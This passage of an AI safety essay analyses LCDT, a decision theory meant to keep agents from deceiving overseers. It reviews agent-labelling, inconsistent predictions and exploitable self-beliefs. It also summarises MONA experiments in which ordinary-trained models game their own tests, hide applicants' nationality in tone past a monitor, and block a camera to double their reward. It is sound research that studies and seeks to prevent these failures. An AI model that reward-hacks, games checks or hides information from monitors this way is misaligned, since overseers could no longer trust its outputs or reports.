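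One commenter worried that a capable agent would adopt the fine-grained description on its own. It might conclude that it can't influence any agent, but that certain inputs to certain biological neural networks produce results it likes. It could also think of its own later self as some logic gates that it can change. The reply was that the model should know when it is splitting an agent into parts, and should still treat the whole as beyond its influence. This describes what the labels have to achieve without giving a method for producing them.

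### Pressure on the labels

Training that rewards results may favour world models that label fewer people, since an agent that has lost the label on the person at the door will ask them instead of walking round. Training for accuracy doesn't counteract this, because the world model makes the same predictions with or without the label.

An LCDT agent sees no benefit in changing how it will decide later, so it won't choose to drop the labels itself. But gradient descent, the usual method for adjusting a neural network, doesn't follow LCDT. A developer could tell the agent not to work through a person at any level of description, but training might then favour models with nothing recognisable as a person at any level.

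One of Shimi and Hubinger's hopes for getting good labels was that learned models, such as language models, would already have the concept of an agent. A commenter argued that this would help an agent see through LCDT. The reply was that it would help LCDT, which needs the model to recognise agents. That is reasonable, since having the concept makes labelling possible, but it doesn't ensure that the model applies the label wherever the agent could influence someone.

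Another idea was to train the agent to copy how people use the philosopher Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, which means predicting a system by treating it as having beliefs and desires. People tend to do this too readily, so the agent's mistakes should be on the safe side. If it labels a thermostat as an agent, it can no longer plan around warming the room, but it doesn't deceive anyone. Many such mistakes could make the agent useless, though, and the habit might not carry over to a model made of cells, since people don't usually think of cells as having intentions.

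Finally, they suggested moving the analysis from causal graphs to finite factored sets, which might help infer such features of the graph from data, though they said they hadn't looked into this in any detail.

### A formal test for agents

A year after the proposal, *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) offered a test that could supply labels. It defines agents as systems that would adapt their behaviour if their actions influenced the world differently.

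Their example is a mouse on ice that can go left or right. It slips the wrong way a quarter of the time, and the cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. Going right finds the cheese with probability

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7

and going left with probability 0.3. If someone moves the cheese so that it is usually on the left, and the mouse has a chance to learn this, it starts going left. A rock that happens to block a pipe doesn't change shape when the pipe gets wider, so it isn't an agent.

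The test gives each variable a second node, its mechanism, which represents the rule that sets the variable's value. The experimenter changes one mechanism at a time and watches which others respond. A variable is a decision if its mechanism responds to changes in something downstream, and stops responding once the variable no longer has any effects. In the door example, suppose the person is told that opening the door now sets off an alarm. They would probably stop opening it, so the test would label their action a decision, whereas an automatic door would keep opening and get no label.

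Kenton and colleagues prove that their procedure recovers the right graph under assumptions that include agents always responding optimally. Under weaker conditions, it finds every decision but may also mislabel other things as decisions, which is the safer kind of error for LCDT. The procedure can also merge two agents that want the same thing into one. This wouldn't matter much to LCDT, because it cuts links both to the agent's own later decisions and to other agents' decisions.

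Other errors would matter more. The test can miss someone whose choices benefit them only through how others respond to their general habits. It also doesn't usually count a trained AI policy as an agent once training is over, because a frozen policy can't adapt when the effects of its actions change. For the policy to count, the system being tested has to include the training process. An LCDT agent that left out the training process might not cut its links to other AIs, and perhaps not those to its own later self, if that self could no longer learn.

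The result also depends on the initial choice of variables. Kenton and colleagues say that what counts as a decision is relative to that choice, and that the level of detail may affect whether the test finds any agents. So the test can label the nodes in a given model, but it doesn't solve the problem of the person made of cells.

### Choosing the level of detail

Several successors to *Discovering Agents* disagree about how serious this dependence is. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) points out that the test finds an agent in a model with mechanism nodes but not in essentially the same model without them. The paper proposes a sliding scale instead of a yes-or-no label. LCDT would then need a threshold on that scale above which it cuts, and nobody has suggested one.

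Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, argue that the dependence is unavoidable, because whether something is an agent depends, for example, on where one draws its boundary and what one counts as a meaningful goal. They offer a philosophical argument and leave a formal proof to later work. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) rejects this view because it would make agency a property of the observer's perspective. The paper proposes that only systems capable of the highest of three classes of information processing can be agents. If this is right, an LCDT designer who labeled everything that meets the condition as an agent would miss no agents, but would also label some systems that aren't agents.

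*Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) is the work most relevant to the person made of cells. It studies when several parts together count as one agent. In one example, a learning system has two components. A critic tries to predict the reward for each action, and an actor picks the action that the critic rates highest. Neither component aims at the reward itself, but the system as a whole does. The paper proves that a simpler model with a single reward-seeking agent correctly predicts how the system behaves, including when someone intervenes on it.

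An LCDT designer could use this method to check a claim that certain cells make up a person. Someone would still have to propose which cells those are and how their states translate into the person's decisions.

Jørgensen and colleagues also prove that a node in a simpler, higher-level model isn't an agent in any interesting sense if the parts that make it up all follow fixed rules and the model keeps every detail of the node's inputs. This might show that an automatic door needs no label. The result can't wrongly rule out a person, because a simple model of a person discards most of the detail (many different sounds all count as "a request"). It doesn't help to identify people either, and Jørgensen and colleagues say that a more complete theory is still needed.

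### Influence through the scoring

Even correct labels may not be enough if the agent's score already reflects its influence on people. Everitt and colleagues had suggested scoring a recommender by the clicks that a model of the user predicts, instead of by real clicks. The recommendation then affects the score through the user model, without passing through a person, so LCDT would not cut this path.

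Kenton and colleagues noticed that this design can fail if the developers fitted the user model to past data. The model may have learned that people click more after extreme posts have changed their opinions. A recommender that maximises predicted clicks will then choose posts that change opinions, even though no arrow in the graph shows this influence. The researchers concluded that one can trust this kind of graph only if nothing else in the model shapes the mechanisms of its ordinary variables. This conclusion limits the theorem from Everitt and colleagues that seemed to guarantee LCDT's safety whatever the probabilities in the model. The theorem still holds for the graph, but the graph can leave out the route by which the agent influences people.

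### The claim that survives

A narrower version of Hubinger's claim is true. Suppose an LCDT agent's model labels every decision that the agent's actions could influence, including its own later ones, and the agent's score doesn't already contain the effects of influencing people. Then the agent never chooses an action for its effect on someone's decision. It has no reason to behave well to get past an overseer, and it won't give up anything to hide its actions.

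The agent may still leave people with false beliefs by accident, exploit their mistaken expectations, or change what their choices lead to. It will repeat any deception in the process it imitates, and it can carry out long plans that don't depend on influencing anyone.

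## Inconsistent predictions and planning around people

Even when every agent in its model is labeled as one, an LCDT agent can predict that people will do things its own action has just made impossible. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, raised this problem in the comments on *LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory*. He asked how the agent could treat a person's decision as independent of its own when what the person can do next often depends on what the agent does now. Collman turned the question into an example.

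### The burnt kite

A person is flying a kite. The agent can either remark on the lovely day or burn the kite. The person then moves the kite left, moves it right, or gestures angrily. In the world model, a person with a kite does each of these with probability 1/3, and a person without one can only gesture angrily.

Collman supposes that the agent's self-prior puts 10% on burning. The agent cuts the link from its action to the person's decision and fills the gap with an average:

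Q(left) = 0.9 × 1/3 = 0.3

Q(right) = 0.9 × 1/3 = 0.3

Q(gesticulates) = 0.9 × 1/3 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.4

Now the agent considers burning the kite. The path from the flame to the kite is purely physical, so LCDT keeps it. In the decision model, the kite is certainly gone, but there is still a 0.9 chance that the person can fly it and a 0.6 chance that they do.

Collman thought this was worse than an ordinary false assumption. An agent can consistently assume that a person will ignore what it does, because that only requires the person to think strangely, but it can't consistently assume that the person has options they don't have. Almost anything the agent does will change somebody's later options at least slightly, so Collman concluded that an agent could consistently believe it influenced nobody only if it also believed it influenced nothing.

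### The replies

Shimi said there was no contradiction, because the agent recomputes the person's behaviour after the cut, which makes the decision model internally consistent. Collman asked for a case where the agent changes a person's options and still draws sensible conclusions about the combined result. Shimi said there was no such case, but that LCDT didn't need one, because an agent can imitate HCH without changing anyone's options. Collman answered that imitation may not require changing people's options, but that anything the agent does will change some of them.

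Holtman noted that a causal model returns a score for every action, however odd the situation. He pictured the person miming kite-flying, perhaps holding a string with nothing on the end. But he worried that the score might be meaningless, "garbage in, garbage out", especially if the agent has learned its model from data in which nobody ever flew a burnt kite.

Suppose the agent gets 1 if the kite moves and 0 otherwise. Chatting is then worth 0.6. Burning the kite is worth 0.6x, where x is the score the model returns for the impossible case in which someone moves a kite that no longer exists. If the model has learned to base its score on the kite, x is 0 and the agent leaves the kite alone. If it has learned to base its score on the person's hands, which worked equally well in all its past data, x is 1. Burning is then worth as much as chatting, so any small benefit from the fire leads the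 agent to burn the kite.

Holtman still thought that a deliberately wrong model could be useful, since it can suppress dangerous incentives and leave the agent fairly good at its job. He regarded consistency as a matter of degree. His own designs mostly model the agent's computer as running different software and leave the outside world as it is. He thought this was more plausible than what LCDT's cuts can produce. Collman accepted that LCDT's models work in their own terms. By "incoherent" he meant that they don't correspond to any way the real world could be.

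Hubinger wrote that he was "pretty willing to bite the bullet on this", because the inconsistency appears only when the agent chooses. The agent learns separately, from a world model in which burnt kites don't fly. He asked Collman what bad things an agent with such a decision model would do.

Byrnes tried to make sense of the agent's reasoning by comparing it to the smoking lesion, a standard puzzle in decision theory. A genetic lesion makes people more likely both to smoke and to get cancer, so smokers get cancer more often even if smoking is harmless. A CDT agent that likes smoking will smoke, because smoking doesn't give anyone the lesion. Perhaps an LCDT agent thinks about the kite in the same way. It may expect that a person won't fly a kite it has burned, but it treats this as settled before it chose and leaves it out of the decision.

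The comparison with the smoking lesion explains how an agent can expect one thing and plan on another. But the smoking lesion diagram has no arrow from smoking to the lesion because smoking doesn't cause it, whereas LCDT cuts the arrow from burning a kite to people's decision to fly it even though burning the kite would stop them. Byrnes called the LCDT agent's causal diagram "wildly implausible" for this reason, and still thought the world model and the cuts were inconsistent.

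The difference also affects how far arguments for CDT support LCDT, since those arguments assume a correct model. Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, asks which decision theory would give people the most utility on average if a policymaker could make a whole population follow it. CDT does at least as well as any theory that tells everyone to do the same thing, provided that the agents' models are correct and that a theory affects utility only through the actions it recommends.

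An LCDT agent uses CDT's formula but deliberately gives up the correct model. If its world model is accurate, the theorem counts against LCDT, since choosing with the world model would serve the agent at least as well. The theorem doesn't refute LCDT, though, because Sjölander considers single decisions by agents who don't interact and measures success by the agents' own utility. Shimi and Hubinger were willing to sacrifice some of that utility to protect the overseers.

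### Two graphs of the same kite

Collman later pointed out that, in the real world, the kite exists if and only if the agent didn't burn it, and also if and only if the person can fly it. A designer could draw a graph in which the kite depends directly on the agent's action, or one in which it depends on what the person can do. The two graphs make the same predictions before the cuts but different predictions afterwards.

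Suppose the agent gains 1 if the kite is gone and loses 0.2 if it burns the kite. In the first graph, burning certainly removes the kite. In the second, the effect has to pass through the person's options, which LCDT treats as part of the person's decision. The agent therefore assigns a probability of 0.1 to the kite being gone, whatever it does.

| Graph | Value of burning | Value of chatting | Choice |
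|---|---|---|---|
| Either graph, before the cuts | 0.8 | 0 | Burn |
| Kite depends on the agent's action, after the cuts | 0.8 | 0 | Burn |
| Kite depends on the person's options, after the cuts | −0.1 | 0.1 | Chat |

How the causal diagram is drawn also determines whether an agent will delete itself to save disk space. If an arrow runs directly from deletion to free space, deletion looks good to the agent. If the path runs through the space that the agent's future self will take up, deletion looks useless, because the agent treats its future self as fixed.

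This objection is more serious than the odd prediction that a person will fly a kite that isn't there. Strange predictions are tolerable if they lead to the intended choices, but here the choice depends on which graph the agent uses, and no observation could settle that because both graphs fit the world equally well. A designer drawing the graph by hand could pick the safer one, but an AI that learned its own graph might end up with either.

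Collman tentatively proposed always using the second kind of graph, which sends effects through agents wherever there is a choice. Suppose the person won't fly the kite for another two months, and many physical events come in between. Directly after the agent's action, the designer adds a node that predicts what the person will be able to do in two months. The agent works out everything in between from that prediction. When it chooses, it treats the new node as part of the person and cuts the link from its action to that node. Taken literally, this would need causes that run backwards in time, but Collman thought some equivalent could be built.

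The contradiction then disappears, because the agent no longer thinks that the kite is both burnt and flying. It thinks that the kite is 90% likely to be intact whether or not the agent tries to burn it.

But the same thing happens to almost everything else the agent might do. A new bridge changes where people can walk, so the agent would think that building one has no effect on whether the bridge exists. LCDT was supposed to allow plans like this. Collman worried that the repair was too limiting for this reason, and didn't think it helped with harmful side effects. He left open how it would affect an agent that only imitates HCH.

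### Working for people

An LCDT agent is indifferent to any reward that a person gives, just as it is to human approval. Holtman pointed out that a random policy then looks as good to the agent as any other.

Imagine a cooking robot whose owner rates each meal out of ten. After a thousand meals, the robot knows that salted soup gets an 8 and unsalted soup a 3. With an even self-prior, it expects 5.5 for either. The ratings have made its world model very accurate but have no influence on what it cooks. Its makers could still use the ratings to retrain it from outside, because LCDT restricts the agent's choices, not the training algorithm. They could also replace the owner with a program that predicts the ratings. The robot would then salt the soup, but it would also have a reason to fool the program if it found a way.

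Holtman expected LCDT to do well when the reward comes from a sensor that the model doesn't label as an agent. The agent can then work towards its goal with little incentive to control or deceive bystanders. He explained that this is because the agent loses some, and potentially all, of its ability to predict how its actions will affect what bystanders do.

That loss has a price even when a sensor gives the reward. Take a warehouse robot approaching a blind corner with a worker behind it. A delivery is worth 1, a collision costs 10, and sounding the horn costs 0.01. The worker steps back 99% of the time on hearing the horn and 50% of the time otherwise. Suppose the robot's self-prior puts 0.9 on driving with the horn and 0.1 on driving without it. In its decision model, the worker then steps back with probability

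0.9 × 0.99 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.941

whatever the robot does.

| Option | Value to a CDT robot | Value to an LCDT robot |
|---|---|---|
| Drive and sound the horn | 0.89 | 0.40 |
| Drive silently | −4 | 0.41 |
| Wait | 0 | 0 |

The LCDT robot drives silently to save the 0.01. It predicts about a 6% chance of a collision, but the true chance is 50%. Its utility function penalizes collisions, but it doesn't count sounding the horn as a way of avoiding them.

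Collman put the general problem to Hubinger in answer to his question about what could go wrong. An LCDT agent will accept an arbitrarily bad outcome that comes about through people's decisions in exchange for a tiny gain by some other route. For example, suppose an agent can save electricity worth ε by switching off a warning sign on a road. Drivers who don't see the sign don't slow down, which raises the expected number of deaths by p. If the agent's utility function counts each death as a loss of H, then

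CDT's value for switching off the sign = ε − pH

LCDT's value for switching off the sign = ε

Both are relative to leaving the sign on. The second line doesn't contain H, so the designers can't solve the problem by telling the agent to care more about deaths. The agent counts harm it causes directly, such as driving into someone who is standing still, but ignores harm that depends on how people respond to its actions.

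Collman expected LCDT agents to behave unacceptably with almost any goal, in almost any environment where they could harm people in this way. Hubinger replied that such faults show up in training, and also proposed having the agent imitate HCH. HCH wouldn't switch off the sign, so a good imitator wouldn't either. This can prevent the harm, but only through the choice of goal. Collman doubted that LCDT would add much to such a system beyond serving as a wrapper around the simulation.

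### MONA

Holtman thought that limiting an agent's time horizon and heavily discounting future rewards were about as useful as LCDT for suppressing deception, and also imperfect. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), from Google DeepMind, develops a method of this kind, called "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". Like LCDT, it stops the agent from working towards its own later rewards, but it also makes people's judgement central to what the agent tries to achieve, which LCDT does not.

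Its target is reward hacking, where a system earns a high reward by doing something its designers wouldn't want. A multi-step hack needs at least two steps that work only in combination, such as disabling a sensor and then exploiting its absence. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the later reward also reinforces the earlier step. MONA trains each step only on its own immediate reward, which has two parts:

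reward for a step = what the step earns now + the overseer's approval

The approval is the overseer's estimate of how much the step will help later. The overseer can look as far ahead as they like, but must judge the step without seeing how it turns out. In the warehouse, an overseer who knows that workers move back when they hear a horn would approve of sounding one. A MONA robot would learn to sound it without predicting the worker's reaction, because the overseer has already predicted it.

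Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three tasks. In the two language-model tasks, they gave both methods the same rewards at each step, so that only the training horizon differed.

In the first experiment, a language model (Gemini 1.5 Flash) wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. Another model graded whether the tests were correct, but not whether they were thorough. Training used 649 problems, with ten runs of each method. After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agent was writing the same trivial test ten times. Asked to sort a list, for example, it tested only a list that was already in order, and its code returned the input unchanged. The MONA agent's code sorted the list. The MONA agent scored lower than the ordinary agent on self-written tests but higher on a separate set of good ones. The experimenters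 had told the model to act as a "bad programmer" because it was otherwise too good at these problems for training to improve it. They thought this instruction might have affected what it learned.

In the second task, the model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected the loan using only the rewritten text. The data were rigged so that the right answer matched the applicant's cash flow 70% of the time and their nationality every time. Each right answer earned 1 and each wrong one lost 1, so the best possible average without using nationality was

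0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 1 = 0.4

MONA reached about 0.4 in its five runs. Ordinary training exceeded that, although a monitor found almost no mention of nationality in the rewritten applications. The ordinary agent had learned to convey nationality through tone. It described the same finances more gloomily when the applicant was English, which in this data meant the right answer was to reject. When the experimenters swapped the nationalities and changed nothing else, the ordinary agent's performance fell sharply, while MONA's didn't change. In one run they accidentally rewarded the ordinary agent for mentioning nationality instead of penalising it, and it still hid the information in the tone. They suspected that the model already tended not to mention nationality before this training.

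The third task, Camera Dropbox, is a game on a four-by-four grid. The agent should push one of two boxes into a hole. A camera ends the game when it sees a box go in, but the agent can block the camera with a box and then push both into the hole for twice the reward. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, reports these figures from the data that the original team released:

| Training | Blocked the camera and scored twice | Did the task as intended |
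|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA | 0.0% | 99.9% |

MONA also removed the hack from an agent that had started out always using it, so it can work even when the agent has already found the hack.

### How much depends on the approval

None of these experiments used human approval. A language model gave approval in the first two tasks, and in Camera Dropbox the experimenters calculated it from a policy that already played the game perfectly and honestly. Real overseers would be less reliable. Farquhar and colleagues added random errors to the calculated approval and found that the agent could still do well without hacking, but needed a longer training horizon when the errors were large. Longer horizons made hacking more likely.

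The agent goes back to hacking when approval depends on results. In another version of the loan task, a frozen copy of the model made the decision, and the approval the agent received for its rewrite depended on whether that decision was right. The agent again hid nationality in the tone, this time to steer the frozen model. The overseer therefore has to judge whether a step looks sensible rather than whether it worked.

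Heath tried replacing the calculated approval in Camera Dropbox with approval from simple trained classifiers. The best of these agents never hacked but did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time. The runs lasted at most 3,072 training steps, compared with about a million in the original, and most configurations had only one run. An agent that usually fails at the task also has little chance to hack, so the absence of hacking is weak evidence of safety.

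The drawback of MONA is that the agent can't learn strategies whose value the overseer doesn't see. Farquhar and colleagues doubt that a MONA agent would have found AlphaGo's "Move 37", which looked like a blunder to top Go players at the time. The agent can still do better than it would by copying an expert. If the approval for a step is the total reward an expert could expect to collect afterwards, the agent picks the step that would be best if the expert took all the later ones. They prove that an agent which chooses this way at every step does at least as well as the expert. They didn't recommend using MONA on the systems of the time, because they thought better monitoring was enough for those.

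### Why these results don't test LCDT

Farquhar and colleagues analyze MONA using the same theorem about control incentives that applies to LCDT. It shows that a MONA agent has no incentive to control later states or rewards, but does have an incentive to control the approval of its current step. The agent would gain by making a human rater think that a bad action will turn out well. LCDT removes that incentive, but also removes the agent's reason to do what the rater wants.

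| Effect of the agent's action | MONA | LCDT |
|---|---|---|
| On a human overseer's rating of that action | Counts | Ignored |
| On the agent's own later decisions | Counts only through approval | Ignored |
| On other people's decisions | Counts only through approval | Ignored |
| On the physical world years later | Counts only through approval | Counts |

MONA is also a training method, whereas LCDT is a decision rule that the trained agent would follow. The agents in these experiments had no labelled causal graph and no self-prior. MONA removes the training reward for multi-step hacks, but its designers say it can't guarantee that the trained agent won't pursue them for reasons of its own. They also tested several learning agents in a series of auctions where two bidders could collude, but left this task out of their main results because the bidders never settled into collusion, even under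 ordinary training.

Working through the three tasks suggests that an LCDT agent would behave quite differently from a MONA agent. It wouldn't hide nationality in the loan applications, because the rewritten text affects the loan decision only through the agent's own later choice. But if its model labelled the monitor as an agent, it would have no reason to avoid mentioning nationality openly.

In the programming task, the agent would probably write easy tests. The tests affect the final score directly, since the score is the share of tests the code passes. Suppose the agent expects its later code to be correct with probability 0.6, and expects faulty code to pass every easy test but only half of the thorough ones. Its expected score is then 1 with easy tests and 0.8 with thorough ones, so it prefers easy tests even if it ignores its influence on its later self. MONA gives no weight to that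 later score when it trains the test-writing step.

An LCDT agent might block the camera too. The camera isn't an agent, and it stays blocked during the agent's later moves, much like the half-built paperclip factory. Each move subtracts 0.01 from the score, and a second box adds 1. If one extra push would cover the camera, the agent makes it when it thinks its later selves are more than about 1% likely to take advantage and score a second box.

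## Beliefs about its own choices and how they can be exploited

When an LCDT agent makes a choice, it believes that the choice won't affect how it acts later. It uses its self-prior to assign fixed probabilities to its later actions. These probabilities are often wrong, because the choice does affect its later actions. The agent still uses them to decide which projects to start, and other people can make money from the mistake.

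### Plans that need a later self

An LCDT agent starts a paperclip factory only because it expects its later self to keep building regardless of what it does now. *LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory* says that this requires "a very specific prior", a strong belief that the agent will take the later action. The paper suggests characterising such priors as a first step towards ruling out these plans.

The more a finished factory is worth, the less confident the agent has to be that it will continue the project. If starting costs 1 and a finished factory is worth F, the agent starts when it gives its later self more than a 1/F chance of finishing. For a factory worth a million, that threshold is one in a million. To prevent the most ambitious plans, a designer would therefore have to push the agent's expectation of continuing almost to zero.

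As Shimi pointed out in the comments, the plan also requires that the agent can build the factory without involving any other agent. It can start if it already has the steel. If it has to order steel from a supplier, it sees no point in doing so, because it assumes that its order won't affect what the supplier does.

The fixed belief also distorts what a project seems to cost. Suppose a job takes five days, each day's work costs 3, and the finished job is worth 10. A CDT agent compares 15 with 10 and doesn't start. Now take an LCDT agent that is sure its later selves will each put in their day's work. It thinks they will do so whether or not it works today, so it compares

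start: 10 − 15 = −5

don't start: 0 − 12 = −12

and starts. The later selves' costs are the same on both lines, so they drop out of the comparison. In general, if c is the probability it gives to the later selves doing their part, it starts whenever 10c is more than 3. It makes a similar comparison each morning, and by the end of the week it has paid 15 for something worth 10. The agent predicted its own behaviour correctly throughout. Its mistake was to think that the later work would happen even if it stayed at home on the first day.

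At the opposite extreme, the agent that expects to do nothing after its present action never starts the factory or the five-day job, however much they are worth. Byrnes, who suggested this agent, specified that it must never update away from this belief. Otherwise, it would see itself act again a moment later and soon expect to keep acting.

Neither kind of agent has much reason to keep itself running. In Collman's example of an agent that deletes itself to free up disk space, suppose the space is worth 0.01 and the agent's later work is worth 100. A CDT agent values deletion at −99.99. An LCDT agent that expects its later self to do the work counts on the 100 either way, so deletion looks like a gain of 0.01. An agent that expects to do nothing later sees the same gain, since it has no later work to lose. (Both cases assume a graph in which deletion frees the space directly.)

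The agent does value its tools, though. Suppose a robot thinks there is a 90% chance that its later self will use its arm for work worth 100. It would give up as much as 90 to protect the arm, because the arm isn't an agent and the work depends on it. But it would give up nothing to protect the processor that makes its decisions, even though the arm is useless without it.

### A contract that defeats any confident self-prediction

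A hypothetical contract shows how someone could exploit these beliefs. A stranger offers the agent 6.50 today in exchange for a promise to pay 10 if it presses a certain button tomorrow. Accepting also installs a small program that makes the agent press the button, and if it declines, it will never press. In the agent's model, the press counts as a decision by its later self.

A CDT agent sees that accepting leads to the press, values the contract at 6.50 − 10 = −3.50, and declines.

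An LCDT agent cuts the link between accepting and pressing. If its self-prior puts probability s on accepting, then

Q(press) = s × 1 + (1 − s) × 0 = s

and accepting is worth 6.50 − 10s. Declining is worth 0, so the agent accepts whenever s is below 0.65.

| Self-prior on accepting | Value it sees in accepting | What it does | What it actually gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.50 | Accepts | −3.50 |
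| 0.5 | 1.50 | Accepts | −3.50 |
| 0.8 | −1.50 | Declines | 0 |
| 1 | −3.50 | Declines | 0 |

If the agent is sure what it will choose, it chooses the opposite. When it is sure it will decline, it expects nobody to press the button, so it accepts. When it is sure it will accept, it expects someone to press the button whatever it does, so it declines.

The only self-prior that can be accurate is 0.65. At that value the agent is indifferent between accepting and declining, so its self-prior is correct if it happens to accept at random 65% of the time. It still loses an average of 0.65 × 3.50, or about 2.28, per offer. An agent that learns from experience loses about as much. If it sets its self-prior to its own past rate of acceptance, it accepts whenever that rate is below 65% and declines whenever it is above. Over 100 offers it accepts about 65 times and loses about 227.

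A high self-prior on accepting does not protect the agent. The agent must give at least one of any two options a probability of one half or less, and the stranger can attach the contract to that option and pay 5.01 for taking it. The agent takes it and loses 4.99. The agent can avoid this only by revising its self-prior after seeing the terms, in which case the stranger has to guess the revised figure.

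The contract works only if the stranger can offer something the agent wants. An agent whose only goal is to match HCH's next answer doesn't care about 6.50, so a stranger can't tempt it this way. The danger is greater for LCDT agents that pursue their own goals in the world.

### How ordinary causal agents lose money

CDT agents can also lose money predictably. *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) describes a seller who offers two boxes for $1 each. The buyer may buy one box or neither. The day before, the seller put $3 in each box she predicted the buyer would not buy, and her predictions are right 75% of the time.

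Whichever box the buyer takes, it holds money only 25% of the time, so the buyer loses on average

1 − 0.25 × 3 = $0.25

A CDT buyer knows that the purchase can't change what is already in the boxes. The seller never expects the buyer to take both boxes, so at least one contains $3. The buyer must therefore think that one of them has at least an even chance of containing $3. That box seems worth at least $1.50, so the buyer pays $1 for it. Right after paying, the buyer realises that the box is probably empty.

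An LCDT agent makes the same bad purchase. The seller filled the boxes before the purchase, so the agent's choice has no causal influence on the seller for LCDT to ignore.

Oesterheld and Conitzer add an earlier step that turns the average loss into a certain one. The seller makes her prediction on Sunday and will offer the boxes on Tuesday. On Monday, she offers to cancel Tuesday's sale for $0.20. A CDT agent can't commit on Monday to refusing the boxes, and it treats its Tuesday choice like any other uncertain event. It foresees that it would buy a box and lose $0.25 on average, so it pays the $0.20. It could have kept all its money by refusing both offers.

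An LCDT agent refuses to pay on Monday because it assumes it can't influence the seller's decision to offer the boxes. It avoids the certain loss of $0.20, but then buys a box on Tuesday and loses $0.25 on average.

If a machine removes the boxes instead of the seller, LCDT has no link to the seller to cut, and the agent can see that paying would make its Tuesday choice harmless. But it still treats that choice as independent of whether it pays. It therefore puts the chance of trying to buy a box at s, where s is now its self-prior on refusing to pay, and it pays if

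0.25s > 0.20

which means if s is above 0.8. As with the contract, an agent that is sure it will refuse to pay will pay, and one that is sure it will pay will refuse.

The seller in the original case has to predict the buyer better than chance. This isn't hard when the buyer is an AI, since anyone with the source code of a deterministic program can predict it perfectly by running it. The stranger with the contract only needs to predict that the agent's self-prior on accepting is below 0.65.

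### Whether Gallow's defence covers LCDT

Some philosophers accept that causal agents lose money like this but deny that it makes them irrational. In *Escaping the Cycle*, Gallow imagines three boxes, A, B and C, whose contents depend on someone's prediction of which box you will end up with. The prediction is right 80% of the time, and each of the other two boxes has a 10% chance of being the predicted one.

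| Prediction | In A | In B | In C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $0 | $100 | −$100 |
| B | −$100 | $0 | $100 |
| C | $100 | −$100 | $0 |

You tell an assistant to fetch A. The assistant takes C off the menu and offers to switch you to B for $60. B is better than A by $100 if the prediction was A or B, and worse by $200 if it was C. You are certain to end up with A or B, so the chance that the prediction was C is 10%, and switching is worth

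0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 200 = $70

A causal agent pays the $60, although it could have named B at the start for free. The box it ends up with is worth nothing on average, so its average loss is $60. Knowing about the offer in advance doesn't help, because if the agent names B first, the assistant will offer C, and if it names C, the assistant will offer A.

Gallow rejects the orthodox form of CDT but accepts this consequence of a weaker causal principle, and calls it "an intrapersonal tragedy of the commons". Each herdsman on a commons does best by grazing one more cow, but together they ruin the pasture. A person at different times is like several people who each choose well but can't bind one another, so a series of rational choices can end badly. Gallow also notes that evidential agents end up poorer than causal ones in some other sequences of choices.

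This defence fits LCDT badly. Gallow's agent loses because its earlier self has no way to stop its later self from paying. In the contract case, the earlier self can easily stop the later one from pressing the button by declining the contract. The agent's world model contains this fact, but the agent ignores it when deciding.

A better defence is that Shimi and Hubinger were trying to prevent deception, not to describe a rational agent, so the money the agent loses is one drawback of preventing deception this way. How much it loses depends on who can make it offers.

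### Forecasts that make themselves true

The self-prior defeats itself in the contract, but elsewhere it can bring about what it predicts. For example, Arun's *Recursive forecasting*, a proposal published by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research in April 2026, considers a model that cares only about scoring well soon after it answers. If developers ask it in August who will win an election in November, they can't check the answer for three months, so the model may write whatever looks impressive to a grader in August.

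The proposed solution is to break the forecast into short steps. In August, the developers ask the model to predict its September answer, which will in turn predict its October forecast. They score each answer against the next, and the October forecast against the actual result. If the August model can foresee a mistake in the September answer, the September model has a reason not to make it. The best strategy at every step should then be to forecast the actual result.

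Errors can still build up. Suppose the candidate's true chance is 50% and the model's bias adds 5 points to each forecast. Its October forecast is 55%. Its September forecast correctly predicts that 55% but adds another 5 points, giving 60%, and its August forecast is 65%. Arun expects training to reduce such biases, because each step now produces an error that the developers can measure. Training pushes this model's beliefs about its later answers towards the truth, whereas an LCDT agent ignores its influence on those answers however much it has learned.

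Recursive forecasting is a proposal, not an experiment, and LCDT appears in it only once, in a discussion of self-fulfilling forecasts. Arun imagines several AI companies using a model to predict whether their competitors will keep to cautious schedules. The model predicts that they will race, each company decides that holding back alone is too risky, and they race. One possible remedy is a model that ignores how its predictions influence other agents, which Arun identifies as an LCDT model. Another is to have the model forecast what would happen if nobody used forecasters like it. Arun says that these remedies have problems and would need some modification to work here.

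To illustrate one of the problems, suppose the model can forecast "race" or "caution" and scores 1 if it is right. The companies race 95% of the time if it says "race", but only 20% of the time if it says "caution". A CDT forecaster says "race" because that forecast comes true 95% of the time, while "caution" comes true only 80% of the time.

An LCDT forecaster ignores its influence on the companies. With self-prior s on saying "race", it puts the chance of a race at

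0.95s + 0.20(1 − s) = 0.20 + 0.75s

and says "race" if this is more than one half, which happens when s is above 0.4. It no longer picks a forecast for its power to make itself true, which removes the incentive that Arun was worried about. But if it already expects to say "race", it says so and the companies probably race. If it expects to say "caution", it says that and they probably don't. Both self-priors look accurate afterwards, so the model's record would give nobody a reason to change either one. Whoever sets the self-prior has in effect chosen what the companies will do.

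Arun also mentions that a model under optimisation pressure might collude with its later instances to make its rewards easier to earn, though it isn't clear how serious this would be. LCDT would remove the forecaster's reason to steer its later answers, but the instances could still all rely on the same self-prior, which is enough to coordinate them in the last example.

### A thousand copies

An adversary can also exploit an LCDT agent's beliefs about where it is. For example, an adversary could bribe the agent to cooperate in the deception problem by rewarding a thousand simulated copies of it. Johannes Treutlein raised this in the comments on *LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory* and credited the idea to James Lucassen.

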